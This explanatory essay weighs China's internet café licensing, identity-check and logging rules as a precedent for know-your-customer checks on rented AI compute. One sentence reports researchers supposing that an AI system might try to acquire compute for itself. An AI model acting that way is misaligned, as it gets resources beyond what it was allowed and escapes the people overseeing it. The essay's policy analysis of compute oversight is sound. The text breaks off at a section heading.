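# China's internet café licensing and identity rules as a precedent for know-your-customer checks on rented AI compute

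## Shared access, anonymous users and the argument from precedent

An internet café charges the public, usually by the hour, to use internet-connected computers. In China, people call these cafés *wangba*, and the legal term is "business site for internet access services". They were one of the main ways to get online there around 2000. From 2001, the Chinese government licensed cafés, required them to check and record customers' identities and keep records of use, and closed many of the smaller ones.

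The shared computers used for AI are very different from those in a café, but they have since raised a similar problem. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, whose processing capacity is usually called compute. Few developers can afford to own enough of it, so most rent, and the company that rents it out may know little about who is using it. Researchers and the US government have proposed requiring such companies to find out, under what banks call "know your customer" (KYC) rules. China's café rules are a possible precedent, but how good a precedent depends on what they did and how much a café has in common with a cloud provider.

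### Why so many people used cafés

About 4.6 million people in China went online through internet cafés at the end of 2000. They made up 20.5 percent of the country's roughly 22.5 million internet users, according to a notice that the State Council (2001), China's cabinet, issued the following April. Some big cities had more than 1,000 cafés. Home was the most common place to go online. MediaPost's *China Home To Over 22.5m Internet Users* reports that just over 60 percent of users went online at home and just under 44 percent at the office. These figures overlap because many people used more than one place.

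The price of home access explains much of the cafés' share of internet users. Harwit and Clark (2001), in *Shaping the Internet in China*, found that early commercial providers charged 400 to 600 yuan a month for 40 hours online, when Beijing's economic output per head was about 14,000 yuan a year. A year's home connection therefore cost the equivalent of a third to a half of output per head, even in one of China's richer cities. The central government forced prices down in March 1999, and a typical monthly bill fell to $15–20, but a subscriber still needed a phone line and a computer. The computer was probably the bigger obstacle. A national Gallup survey, taken when China had at least 100,000 cafés, found that only one household in eight owned a computer. Cafés spread the price of each machine over everyone who used it. By 2007, when most of the growth in café use was rural, customers paid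 2 or 3 yuan an hour, mostly to play online games, according to Pew Research Center's *Internet Cafes in Rural China*.

### What a shared machine hides

When the police want to trace a message posted on a website, the site has a record of the time and the network address it came from, and the internet provider can identify the subscriber using that address. If the subscriber is a household, there are only a few possible senders. A café has many more, because its machines typically share one outward-facing address and each machine gets a new user every hour or two. A café with 50 machines, open 14 hours a day, can serve 350 people a day if each stays two hours. If they pay cash and nobody writes down who sat where, nothing connects the message to a particular person.

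China already had records of both home subscribers and website visitors before the café campaign of 2001. Home subscribers had been required to register with the police since 1996, though Harwit and Clark thought this had more psychological than practical effect. From October 2000, content sites had to hand over records of their visitors for the previous 60 days on demand. These records are little help in identifying a café's customers, because the visitor record leads to the café's address and the subscriber record leads to its owner.

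The word "anonymous" can describe three different kinds of café customer. Strictly, a user is anonymous when nobody, including the operator, can connect the session with a person or with that person's other sessions. A pseudonymous user has a lasting handle, such as an account name or a prepaid card, so the operator can tell that Monday's customer came back on Thursday without knowing who the customer is. The third kind of user is identifiable to the operator but not to others. People in the chat room see a nickname, while the operator holds a record of the user's legal name. A real-name rule makes this third arrangement a legal requirement. It ends anonymity towards the operator, and so towards anyone who can compel the operator to open its records, but it can leave users as anonymous to each other as before.

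China used four instruments on the cafés:

- **Venue licence:** official permission without which a business may not offer shared access at all. Decree 363, the State Council's café regulation, has required one since November 2002.
- **Identity check:** the operator compares the customer with a document or record that shows who the customer is, and registers the result.
- **Usage log:** the operator's record of who used which machine or account, when, and for what recorded activity.
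- **Closure:** the authorities shut the venue, or cut off its connection.

These measures depend on one another. An identity check is hard to enforce at an unlicensed café because inspectors may not know the café exists, and an owner who does not expect to lose the business has little reason to keep a careful log. The April 2001 notice from China's State Council already combined several of the measures. It ordered a three-month campaign in which cafés with existing approvals had to register again, authorities were to shut those that did not meet the conditions, and internet providers were to cut off violators. Nobody could approve a new café until the campaign was over. The stated reason was that disorderly cafés exposed young people to erotic material, gambling, violence and superstition, and threatened social stability. The notice does not mention tracing café customers.

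### Renting compute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines the cloud as computing resources that people access over the internet instead of on a local computer. Ramzanali (2025) describes the data centres behind it as giant warehouses of servers that use hundreds of megawatts of electricity and millions of gallons of cooling water a day. According to an article in Lawfare, the cloud business began in the 2000s, when big internet platforms started renting out their spare servers.

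A customer who rents compute opens an account, chooses a type and number of chips, and gets remote control of them, with freedom to install any software. The provider bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and compute providers range from the largest cloud companies to small hosts and resellers. A small order may need little more than a payment card. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that an order for the thousands of chips a leading model requires usually goes through a sales team. The provider may then look into the customer simply to make sure it will be paid. Chips are scarce enough for that to matter. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that rental prices for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen 40 percent.

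Using a finished AI model differs from renting compute, even though both rely on the same sort of chip. A person using a chatbot, or a company sending requests to a model through a programming interface (API), does not choose what software the chips run. The model's provider chooses the software, receives every request, and can log or refuse it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, treats identity checks on API customers as a separate measure from full KYC. Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents from users in defined circumstances.

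A provider of raw compute sees much less. It knows the type of chip, the number of hours and how the chips are networked, because it needs these to fill the order and send the bill. Confidentiality terms keep it out of the customer's code and data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes looking in technically impossible. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that the non-confidential information is still enough to estimate how much computation a customer has done and of what type, such as large-scale training (building a model) or inference (running one). The quantity is simple to work out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum for each customer:

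Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer who runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, uses about 10^24 operations. A log of this kind measures how much computation the customer used, but not what it was for.

The café precedent begins to look relevant because renting compute, unlike buying chips, leaves the machine with the operator. According to GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a government that controls chip exports has no say over a chip after the sale, whereas an IaaS provider can recheck a customer's identity at any time and cut off access.

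### Knowing the customer

A data centre's customer is often a company, which is harder to identify than a person at a café keyboard. Banks address this problem with KYC checks. A bank must *identify* the customer (take a name, an address, a registration number), *verify* those details against documents or registries, find the *beneficial owner*, *monitor* the account while it is open, and *report* suspicious activity to the government. US law also requires banks to assess risk and scrutinise riskier customers more closely.

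The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. Identifying the beneficial owner needs a separate step because a recently created company with a hired director can pass identification and verification using its real name and registration number, without revealing who is behind it.

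China already has a real-name rule for rented servers, but it requires much less than the full KYC checks that banks carry out. The *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2022) requires companies that offer cloud services or server hosting to ask users for their real identity and refuse those who will not give it. Hosting companies must also watch for customers who use their services to support fraud. But the duty to identify beneficial owners falls on banks and payment companies. Microsoft tells business customers of its Azure cloud in China that they must show their state-registered licence for real-name verification. The licence identifies the company renting the servers but not who controls it.

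Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Accounts and bills leave traces, so these customers were not strictly anonymous, but an account under an unverified name is pseudonymous at best. Egan and Heim also raised the possibility that an AI system might try to acquire compute for itself, in which case the provider would need to establish that a legitimate legal entity was behind the account.

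### The argument

Proposals for KYC on compute usually cite banking as their precedent, and Egan and Heim model their scheme on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls KYC for compute analogous to KYC in finance, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces the practice to efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing. Banking is a natural choice because it has decades of experience with KYC, though some of that experience is discouraging. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers also learned to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

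Still, a bank looks after money, while a café rented out time on a machine. Many cafés were also small shops with no compliance department, which is closer to the situation of a minor chip host than anything in banking. On those two points the café is arguably the better comparison. Nobody appears to have made it in print, so the argument that follows belongs to no one in particular. It seems worth testing all the same:

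1. China's café rules achieved their aims.
2. Renting compute is like using an internet café in the respects that matter.
3. The costs of similar rules for compute would be acceptable.

Therefore, a similar approach should govern rented compute.

Whether the first premise is true depends partly on which aims it means. The State Council cited young people and social stability, whereas a compute regulator would mostly want to know who is training a powerful model. The café rules could have kept schoolchildren off the computers without helping to trace anyone, or the reverse. And if people left the cafés because computers got cheaper, the rules did not cause them to leave.

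The "respects that matter" in the second premise vary with the instrument. For a usage log, what matters is what the operator can see. For an identity check, it is whether the person or company that shows the document is the one that uses the machine. For closure and refusal of service, it is whether the customer can go elsewhere, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among other providers or countries.

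The phrase "a similar approach" in the conclusion is also vague, because China used four instruments together. Most proposals for compute adopt the identity check and the usage log but leave out the licence for the venue. The US rule of November 2026 does use licensing, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as depending partly on where a data centre's customers or their parent companies have their headquarters. If the café rules worked mainly because the authorities closed thousands of venues and could monitor the rest, a scheme that copies only the identity checks and logs would leave out the main reason the rules worked.

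On the third premise, the Chinese government was willing to impose a burden on café owners and their customers that another government, or the people who would bear it, may not accept.

If any premise fails, the argument fails, but KYC for compute might still be a good idea for other reasons, including the banking ones. The likeness between cafés and compute can also count against the proposal, because if the café rules did little, a closer resemblance is a reason to expect less from the same rules for cloud providers.

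## The licence: who was allowed to run an internet café

### The 2001 measures and the 2002 fire

Alongside the campaign of April 2001, the Ministry of Information Industry (2001) issued licensing rules jointly with the police and culture ministries and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, which registered businesses. Anyone who wanted to open a café first applied to the local police and the local culture department, which had 30 days to give their approval. The applicant then applied to the provincial telecoms authority, which had 60 days to decide on an operating permit, and finally registered the business. Internet providers acted as a second check on the licence, because they could not connect a café that lacked any of these papers.

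In other ways the 2001 rules were looser than those that followed. Owners chose their own opening hours. Children could come in on public holidays between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., though those aged 14 or younger had to bring a guardian. Cafés had to keep records of use for 60 days, but the rules did not require them to check customers' identities. In the notice that launched the campaign, the General Office of the State Council even credited cafés with spreading knowledge of the internet among young people.

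In June 2002 a fire in an unlicensed café in Beijing killed 24 or 25 people (sources differ, and one news agency report misdates the fire to August). On 29 September the State Council issued Decree 363, the *Regulation for Administration of Internet Access Service Places* (2002), which replaced the 2001 measures from 15 November. Its fire-safety rules forbid cafés to put fixed bars on their doors and windows, lock their exits during business hours or let customers smoke. The 2001 measures had required only safe premises with safety equipment. The fire may explain the decree's timing, but it does not explain why the decree also banned minors from cafés altogether, limited opening hours to between 8 a.m. and midnight, and introduced identity checks.

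Decree 363 also transferred responsibility for the operating permit from the telecoms authority, which had issued it under the 2001 measures, to the culture department, which issued a new Network Culture Service Permit. The government was probably more worried about games, films and what young people were exposed to, which a culture department deals with, than about the connections a telecoms regulator oversees.

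### Getting a permit in 2002

Under the original text of the decree, an owner went through these steps in order:

1. The owner applied to the culture department of the county or a higher level of government, with proof of identity, proof of funds, the company's articles and reserved name, and either a title deed or a letter of intent to lease. The department had 20 working days to decide whether preparations could begin.
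2. The owner fitted out the café and asked the police to inspect its network security and fire safety. The police had 20 working days to visit and decide.
3. The owner took the police approval back to the culture department, which had 15 working days to make a visit of its own and issue the permit.
4. The owner registered with the industry and commerce authority, received a business licence and could open.

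The deadlines add up to 55 working days, or eleven weeks, not counting fitting out and final registration. The 2001 measures had allowed 90 days, so on paper the decree was a little quicker. An office that refused an application had to give its reasons in writing. But the decree does not treat silence as approval, so an owner whose application went unanswered could not open.

The preliminary approval gave owners some protection. A letter of intent to lease was enough at that stage, so someone whose site was too close to a school could find out before signing the lease and buying 50 computers. The police inspected the café later, once it was finished.

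To get the permit, the café had to be an enterprise with its own name, address, organisational structure and articles of association, so a person could not simply charge others to use computers at home. It needed adequate capital, premises that met the fire rules, a system for managing network security, and qualified staff for security, management and technical work. The Ministry of Culture set the minimum floor area, the minimum number of computers and the space for each one. No café could open within 200 metres of a primary or secondary school, or in a residential building. The café also had to fit within the limits that the ministry and the provincial culture department set on the number and location of cafés. Computer rooms that schools and libraries ran for their own users were exempt from these rules.

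One condition of the licence was a fixed network address. China Daily's English version, *Regulations on Administration of Business Premises for Internet Access Services* (2015), misleadingly translates this as "permanent website address", but the Chinese phrase refers to the address from which the café connects. If that address never changes, the police can identify the café by looking up an address from a website's visitor records in a list. Cafés also had to use a licensed internet provider and connect customers' computers through a local network, not directly to the internet. Every customer's traffic therefore passed through equipment that the owner controlled and could use to log it.

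The permit covered the café as the inspectors had seen it. An owner who wanted to move or rebuild the café, or change the number of computers, had to go back to the office that had approved it. Lending, renting out or selling the permit was illegal.

### Penalties

The decree's heaviest penalties were for running a café without a permit. The industry and commerce authority, alone or with the police, sealed the premises and seized the equipment. If the offence was not serious enough for criminal prosecution, the authority confiscated the equipment and the illegal income and imposed a fine of five to ten times the café's turnover. Where turnover was below 10,000 yuan, the fine was 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The 2001 measures had set the fine at 10,000 to 30,000 yuan regardless of turnover.

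Licensed cafés faced much smaller fines for most offences. An owner who let in a minor, stayed open after midnight, failed to check identity documents or deleted records too early could expect a warning and perhaps a fine of up to 15,000 yuan. The 2001 measures had set higher fines for record-keeping failures, at 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. Licensed cafés could also be fined two to five times their turnover, but only if the owner lent out the permit or used the café for banned content. In serious cases the authorities could suspend the business or revoke the permit.

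The fine for running a café without a permit can be much larger than the fine for skipping identity checks. As a rough example, a café with 50 machines, all busy for 14 hours a day at 2 yuan an hour (the lower of the rural prices in 2007), takes in 1,400 yuan a day. If it has a permit, the maximum fine for skipping identity checks is about eleven days' takings. If it has run for 30 days without a permit, it has taken in 42,000 yuan and faces a fine of 210,000 to 420,000 yuan, and it also loses the income and the machines.

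For a licensed owner, losing the permit was therefore a greater threat than an ordinary fine. Revocation also barred the café's legal representative or manager from holding the same position at another café for five years. The same bar applied to the person in charge of an unlicensed café that the authorities shut down. The 2001 measures had been harsher on paper, because anyone who lost a permit could never apply for another. But if a company held the permit, its manager could perhaps have returned with a new company. The 2002 rule prevented this by barring the manager personally.

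The decree's ban covers the people who officially run a café but does not mention its owners, so a banned manager could presumably keep the profits of a café that a cousin officially ran. The decree requires nothing like the checks that banks must carry out to identify beneficial owners.

Even the fine for running an internet café without a licence can be modest. In June 2024 the culture enforcement team of Xiang'an district, in the southern Chinese city of Xiamen, found a nameless café whose owner, surnamed Chen, had no permit. A month later the team closed it, confiscated its 11 computers and monitors, and fined Chen 10,000 yuan, the decree's minimum for this offence.

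### How the procedure changed

The State Council has revised Decree 363 five times, in 2011, 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2024. The fines in the current text are the same as in 2002, but the order of the steps and the division of work have changed.

| Version | Business registration | Police check of network security | Fire safety | Who acts against cafés without a permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | After the permit | Before opening | Police inspection before opening | Industry and commerce authority |
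| 2016 | Before the application | Before opening | Police inspection before opening | Culture department |
| 2019 | Before the application | Before opening | Separate approval under fire law | Culture department |
| 2022 | Before the application | Signed promise before opening, inspection within 20 working days after | Separate approval under fire law | Culture department |
| 2024 | Before the application | Inspection within 20 working days after opening | Separate approval under fire law | Culture department |

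The 2016 version of the regulations, which the culture and tourism bureau of Dalian's Xigang district has reprinted, requires owners to have a business licence when they first apply, whereas the 2002 text had them obtain it at the end of the process. The change was probably made when the State Council (2016) amended 66 regulations at once to streamline approvals.

The State Council's 2019 text has the culture department closing unlicensed cafés, but the 2019 decision changed only the article on the application procedure, so the department must have taken over this role in 2011 or 2016. The later date seems likelier because the transfer fits with the change that had owners register the business before getting a permit. Under that order, a café without a permit can still be a properly registered company, so the industry and commerce authority has no breach of its own rules to act on. That authority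 still deals with people who have no business licence at all.

Until May 2022, the police had to visit an internet café and approve its network security before it could open. The State Council had separated fire approval from this check in 2019. Its 2022 decision, in force from 1 May that year, replaced the police approval with a signed undertaking from the owner that the café met the security conditions. The police then inspected the café within 20 working days of its opening. If it fell short, they could issue a warning, impose a fine of up to 15,000 yuan or suspend the business, and the culture department could revoke the permit. Xinhua's *China amends regulations to further cut red tape* (2022) reported that the purpose was to reduce paperwork for businesses. The State Council's decision of December 2024 dropped the undertaking but kept the inspection.

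An owner no longer needs security approval from the police before opening, and a new café can run for four weeks before the police check its systems. The culture department still visits before it issues a permit, and it has to check that the café has a network security system, though its officials presumably know less about such systems than the police do. It also has to tell the police promptly about new permits. The government has given up a little of its ability to trace customers, because if the logging does not work in those first weeks, there may be no usable record of who was there.

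The rules have also become milder because the fines have not changed since 2002. Chinese incomes have risen many times over, so a fine of 15,000 yuan hurts an owner much less than it did then. A newer article, already in the 2019 text, may partly make up for this by requiring the culture department to run a credit-rating system for cafés and publish the penalties it imposes, so that a small fine can now also damage a café's reputation.

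### Licence, registration and cap

Through all these revisions, the café permit remained a licence, so nobody may open a café until the authorities agree. Registration is a weaker requirement, because a business only has to tell the authorities that it exists. China's *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, partly translated by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, require a licence for commercial internet services but only registration for non-commercial ones. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the authorities can reject a permit application, whereas they presumably do not refuse a registration.

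The 2022 decision replaced the licence for schools that train security guards with a registration. These schools used to need a permit from the police. Since May 2022 they can start teaching and then have 30 days to send the police evidence that they meet the conditions. A school that does not register, or falls below the standard, gets a warning and an order to correct the problem, and in serious cases a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The police still know where the schools are and can inspect them, but they cannot stop a school from opening and have no permit to revoke. The decision also relaxed the procedure for internet cafés, but by much less.

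A government that only wanted to know which companies rent out AI chips could stop at registration, although it would miss any company that did not register. A licence also lets the government refuse applicants, set conditions in advance and threaten to withdraw permission later. That threat can help enforce other duties even where the fines are small, as with the cafés' identity checks. Large fines could serve the same purpose without a licence, provided that the business is big enough to pay them and cannot disappear to avoid them.

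Most of the decree's conditions concern how a café is equipped and run, and any number of cafés could meet them. But there is also a limit on the total number of cafés, so an owner can satisfy every other condition and still be refused because the area already has as many as the province wants. In February 2007, the Culture Ministry barred all new cafés for the rest of the year, according to *中国におけるインターネットカフェ関連法令* (2012), a Japanese survey of China's café laws. The minimum size similarly excludes people who may be able to check identity cards but cannot afford enough floor space.

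A cap on the number of cafés can make identification rules easier to enforce, though it does not itself identify customers. The same inspectors have fewer cafés to visit, and owners have more to lose when a permit is hard to replace. Conditions on conduct have this effect only if they are expensive enough to drive businesses out. For compute, a cap would also restrict the supply of something already scarce, so a regulator who wanted to identify customers would need a separate reason to impose one.

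Scarce permits also encourage people to evade the rules. An owner can rent a spare permit to someone who could not get one, an official can sell an approval, and an applicant with no chance of a permit may open without one. The State Council seems to have expected all of this in 2002. Decree 363 bans lending permits, sets fines for unlicensed trading, and forbids the departments that supervise cafés, and their staff, to run one or take part in its business, even indirectly. Officials who approve an unqualified café in return for money face demotion, dismissal or prosecution, as do those who find a violation and ignore it.

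## The identity check and the usage log

The authorities learned from the permit system where a café was and who ran it, but they relied on the owner to identify its customers. Article 23 of Decree 363 sets out the owner's duties.

### What Article 23 requires

In China Daily's English version, the article first requires a café to "check and register" each customer's identity card or another valid document. An owner who copies down card numbers but never looks at the customers has registered them without checking them, and will not notice a borrowed card.

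In the English version, the café must also record "relevant log-on information". The Chinese phrase is looser, closer to "relevant information about going online", and the decree does not define it. It could mean the times a customer started and stopped, or it could include the websites visited.

Owners must keep both the register and the log for at least 60 days, and may not change or delete anything during that time. They must produce both records when the culture department or the police make a lawful inquiry. The article does not mention a court or a warrant, and it sets no deadline for deleting the records.

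The State Council's December 2024 revision keeps this duty in full but relaxes the procedure for opening a café.

Owners must also have a system for patrolling the room, under Article 19. If staff find a customer doing something illegal, they must stop it at once and report it to the culture department and the police. Article 14 forbids customers to look up or publish ten kinds of content, including state secrets, rumours that disturb social order, obscenity and anything that harms "social ethics". Article 15 bans spreading viruses and breaking into computer systems, and Article 18 bans gambling.

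A patrol can catch only what is on the screen when someone walks past, and a customer who sees the owner coming can close the window. The log lets the authorities investigate afterwards if the patrol missed something or the owner chose not to report a regular customer. The decree also makes it a separate offence for owners to switch off the required technical measures without permission.

### One address, a hundred seats

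Article 16 requires customers' computers to connect through a local network, where they usually share one public IP address. Only the café's router links each connection to a particular computer, so outsiders need the café's records to trace it.

Take a hypothetical café with 100 seats. Somebody there posts a message on a website at 21:14, and the police want to know who. The website and the internet provider can lead them to the café, where perhaps 80 people were online at the time. The router's record then shows that the connection came from seat 37, and the café's log has these entries:

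| Seat | Start | End | Identity card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 19:50 | 21:40 | Customer A |
| 37 | 20:05 | 21:10 | Customer B |
| 37 | 21:12 | 22:30 | Customer C |

Customer C, or someone using C's card, sent the message. The police need the seat, the time and the card to work this out. Without the seat, they have only a list of everyone in the room. Without the time, they cannot choose between B and C, and without the card, they know only that someone sat at seat 37.

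Small clock errors matter as well. If the café's clock runs five minutes slow, an officer who looks up 21:14 in the log will find C, even though B was still in the seat when the message was sent.

The retention period can also be too short. Websites also had to keep visitor records for 60 days, and both periods start on the same evening. Suppose a complaint takes seven weeks to reach the police, and the website and the internet provider then need two weeks to answer. The police arrive at the café on day 63, when the owner may already have lawfully deleted the records.

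### From ledgers to card readers

Decree 363 does not prescribe a method of registration, so a paper ledger would satisfy the wording of Article 23. But a ledger is slow to search, and an owner can fill it with invented names later. It also links a customer to a machine only if someone writes down the seat.

From 2003, local authorities across China began to require café customers to show their identity cards, register under their real names and apply for an electronic card to use in cafés. They said this was to keep minors out. A café can do the full check once, when it issues the electronic card, and let the customer swipe it on later visits. Swiping is quicker, but a café card is presumably easier to lend to a friend than an identity card.

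Software made the log much easier to keep. A café that charges by the hour has to time each session anyway, so its billing program already records the session times the police need. If the program unlocks a machine only after the clerk has entered the customer's identity, it also records who used the machine. China began issuing identity cards with chips in 2004, and a reader can take the name and number straight from the chip. That prevents typing mistakes and defeats crude forgeries, but it doesn't stop a customer from using someone else's genuine card.

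An electronic register can also send its entries to the police as customers arrive. Article 23 requires owners only to answer inquiries, so any live connection has to be based on other rules. A live feed lets the police search every customer's entry, whereas with inquiries they have to ask about a particular person, and the owner learns who that is.

Café management has since started to move onto remote servers. In 2025 the Ministry of Culture and Tourism issued *Cloud service platform of internet service business site*, a technical standard for the cloud platforms that cafés use. It includes a subsystem for managing cloud devices. Face scans, which compare the customer with the photograph on file, are better documented at cloud providers than at cafés.

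### Skipped checks and borrowed cards

There seems to be no reliable national figure for how often cafés skipped the identity check or accepted someone else's card. The decree lists failing to check documents and altering or deleting the records as separate offences, which shows that the State Council expected violations but is weak evidence of how common they were.

The incentives make a good deal of evasion likely. A 16-year-old cannot lawfully come in, so an owner who checks honestly must turn away a paying customer. If the clerk registers an adult's card instead, the owner earns the fee, and an inspector who reads only the register will find nothing wrong. The decree penalises the café for a bad check, so the teenager risks little under the decree itself.

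A borrowed card can be worse for tracing than no card, because the police will look for the wrong person. If the entry for seat 37 is blank, they at least know that the user is unidentified.

The evidence of borrowed identities is firmer for the wider internet, where China later applied similar rules. Jones Day's *China's New Cybersecurity Law Brings Enforcement Crackdown* (2017), a law firm's survey of early cases, reports that regulators in Zhejiang province accused Taobao, the country's largest shopping site, of selling network accounts. They ordered two other platforms to stop registering new users for seven days because of irregular accounts. In 2026, an official note to the Ministry of Public Security's draft *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law* still described phone cards and accounts obtained outside the real-name system as widely used in online crime. The draft would ban using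 somebody else's identity details or business licence. It would also ban holding, without good reason, large numbers of accounts registered to others. These sources don't give a rate for cafés, but they suggest that people kept finding ways to borrow identities long after checks became electronic.

### How the real-name rule spread

China introduced identity checks early at internet cafés because so many strangers shared the machines. Over the next two decades, it extended the checks to other services. By March 2005, several leading universities had turned their online message boards into real-name forums for their own campuses, and large microblog sites adopted real-name registration in March 2012. That December, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress required people to identify themselves to get phone service or internet access, or to post publicly.

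Mobile numbers came next, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (2013). These made it much easier for other services to identify people, because once a phone company has tied a number to a person, a website can send a code to that number instead of checking an identity card. Rules from 2015 required real identities behind online accounts, while still allowing users to choose the name that others saw. In May 2017, Baidu and the question-and-answer site Zhihu began asking users to link a phone number.

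The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, put the duty into a national statute. Article 26 of the amended law, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires companies to ask for users' true identities before providing internet access, phone lines, domain names, messaging or publishing services. They must refuse anyone who does not comply. The law also requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months, three times as long as Decree 363 requires of cafés. If a café's local network counts as a network under this law, which seems likely, its owner now has to keep some records for the longer period.

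These changes made the café's records less important. If the sender of the 21:14 message had to log in to an account linked to a phone number, the police can trace the sender through the website and the phone company without visiting the café. They still need the café's records when the website is abroad or requires no account, or when the account is borrowed.

The newest layer is a state service that confirms people's identities for companies. The Ministry of Public Security and five other bodies issued the *Measures for the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025), which took effect on 15 July 2025. Under the measures, a person can obtain a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the person's identity but does not display it. A "network certificate" carries the number and can prove to a website that a verified person is behind an account.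 If the website has no legal need for further details, it receives only the confirmation.

A café owner holds the customer's name and the authorities have to ask for it, but a website that accepts a network number may never learn the name, while the state can look it up. This protects users from careless or dishonest companies, though not from the government. The service is voluntary under the 2022 anti-fraud law. It covers only natural persons, so a company that wants to rent servers cannot get a network number for itself.

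### What a cloud provider must verify

The real-name article of the Cybersecurity Law does not mention cloud services, but regulators soon applied it to them. In September 2017 the telecoms regulator of Guangdong province found that Alibaba Cloud, which Jones Day describes as China's largest cloud provider, had failed to require true identities before giving users network access. *Alibaba's cloud service receives correction order over failure to authenticate user identities* (Xu, 2017) reported the order at the time. Alibaba Cloud had to correct the problem, and Jones Day mentions no fine. A small Shenzhen company that sold internet phone services without checking identities, in breach of the same article, was fined 50,000 yuan and had to suspend business.

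The anti-fraud law, in force since December 2022, removed the doubt by naming cloud services in its real-name rule, Article 21. The article also names proxy services, which hide many users behind one address much as a café's router does. A provider that fails to apply the rule faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, according to China's National People's Congress. The corresponding maximum for a café is 15,000 yuan. The people directly responsible at the provider can also be fined up to 200,000 yuan.

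The duty applies when the provider signs the contract or confirms the service. Article 21 sets no minimum order size, so the rule covers a student's cheap virtual server as well as a cluster of a thousand AI chips. It does not prescribe a document or a face scan, so in practice the check depends on what providers ask for.

Alibaba Cloud customers must pass the identity check before they can buy, renew or use most services, according to the company's *Identity verification overview*. Individuals can authorise the payment app Alipay to share an identity it has already verified, or they can enter their name and identity number and complete a face scan. For companies, Alibaba Cloud recommends a face scan of the legal representative, the person who acts for the company in law. Otherwise, the company sends a photograph of its business licence and one further proof, such as a company bank card or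 the legal representative's Alipay account.

Other providers ask for similar things:

- Huawei Cloud has customers complete real-name authentication before they buy servers.
- Amazon Web Services requires the contact person for an account in its China regions to give a name that matches an identity document, and a mainland mobile number. The phone company will already have registered that number to somebody.
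- China Telecom, which rents out cloud desktops, requires photographs of both sides of the customer's identity card and then a face scan. A cloud desktop is a computer that the customer uses from a distance, so it is probably the nearest thing on the market to a café seat.
- SiliconFlow, an AI cloud company, does not let unverified accounts add funds.

Some of these checks are stronger than a café clerk's glance at a card. A borrowed card is not enough to pass a face scan unless its owner helps. But a café is supposed to check every visitor, whereas the scan takes place when the customer verifies the account. The customer can then give the password to somebody else. The anti-fraud law bans people from selling, renting out or lending their internet accounts, with fines and up to 15 days' detention in serious cases. It also requires providers to check again when an account looks suspicious.

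Alibaba Cloud's rules can leave it unclear who is behind an account. One identity card can verify up to six accounts, and one company up to ten, with more available on request. The payer may differ from the person who passed the check, because Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification* allows customers to pay from a relative's or a company's Alipay account. The minimum age for verification is 14, so a 15-year-old who is too young to enter an internet café can still pass the check for renting a server.

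If the 21:14 message had come from a rented server, the police would have traced its address to the cloud provider and used the provider's customer file in place of the café's register. For an individual customer, the file would probably give them a name. For a corporate customer, it would give them the company and its legal representative, but not necessarily the employee who was logged in or the person who controls the company.

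Whether a customer must register also depends on where the server is. Alibaba Cloud's *Who is required to complete real-name registration*, written for users of its international site, requires registration from those who buy services in mainland China, citing the legal requirements that apply there. A foreign customer must therefore register to rent a server in the mainland. This implies that the customer might avoid this particular check by choosing a server elsewhere.

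The draft cybercrime law would extend these duties. The ministry released it on 31 January 2026 and took comments until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). It had not been enacted as of February, according to NPC Observer's tracking page, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, argues that the law would extend real-name registration to the infrastructure beneath websites and apps. Customers of server hosting and similar services would have to register their "scope of use" as well as their identity. The draft does not explain how detailed that must be, and a regulator would learn far more from "training a language model on 2,000 chips" than from "business computing".

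The Ministry of Public Security's draft would also explicitly forbid anyone to supply cloud computing or rented compute to a customer they know is using the internet for crime. Cloud providers would have to detect and block illegal websites, malicious code, networks of hijacked computers and unauthorised virtual private networks. This resembles the café owner's duty to patrol the room, but providers would not have to detect the training of a powerful AI model. Companies that offer AI services, which can see what their users ask for, would have to watch for AI misuse, such as producing malicious code in bulk.

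## Closures, chains and unlicensed cafés

The identity check and the usage log relied on café owners' fear of losing their permits, but in early 2002 most owners had no permit. China then had an estimated 200,000 internet cafés, and fewer than half had registered legally. Of Beijing's 2,992 cafés, 70 held every certificate and licence they needed, 889 held some, and 2,033 held none.

IPS, a news agency, reported in June 2002 that 2,200 of Beijing's 2,400 cafés were illegal, while Time's *China, Unplugged* (2002) put the number of unlicensed cafés nationwide at 150,000. These figures are rough, because hidden businesses are hard to count and a café missing one document could be classed as legal or illegal. On any of them, though, the typical café in 2002 was breaking the law.

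Some owners had tried to comply. One told The Christian Science Monitor (*China wrestles an online dragon*) that he had invested half a million yuan (about $60,000), partly in new wiring and a fire exit, but called getting the licences "endless". He needed permits from four ministries, and after the Beijing fire of June 2002 he faced indefinite closure anyway.

### Ten years of campaigns

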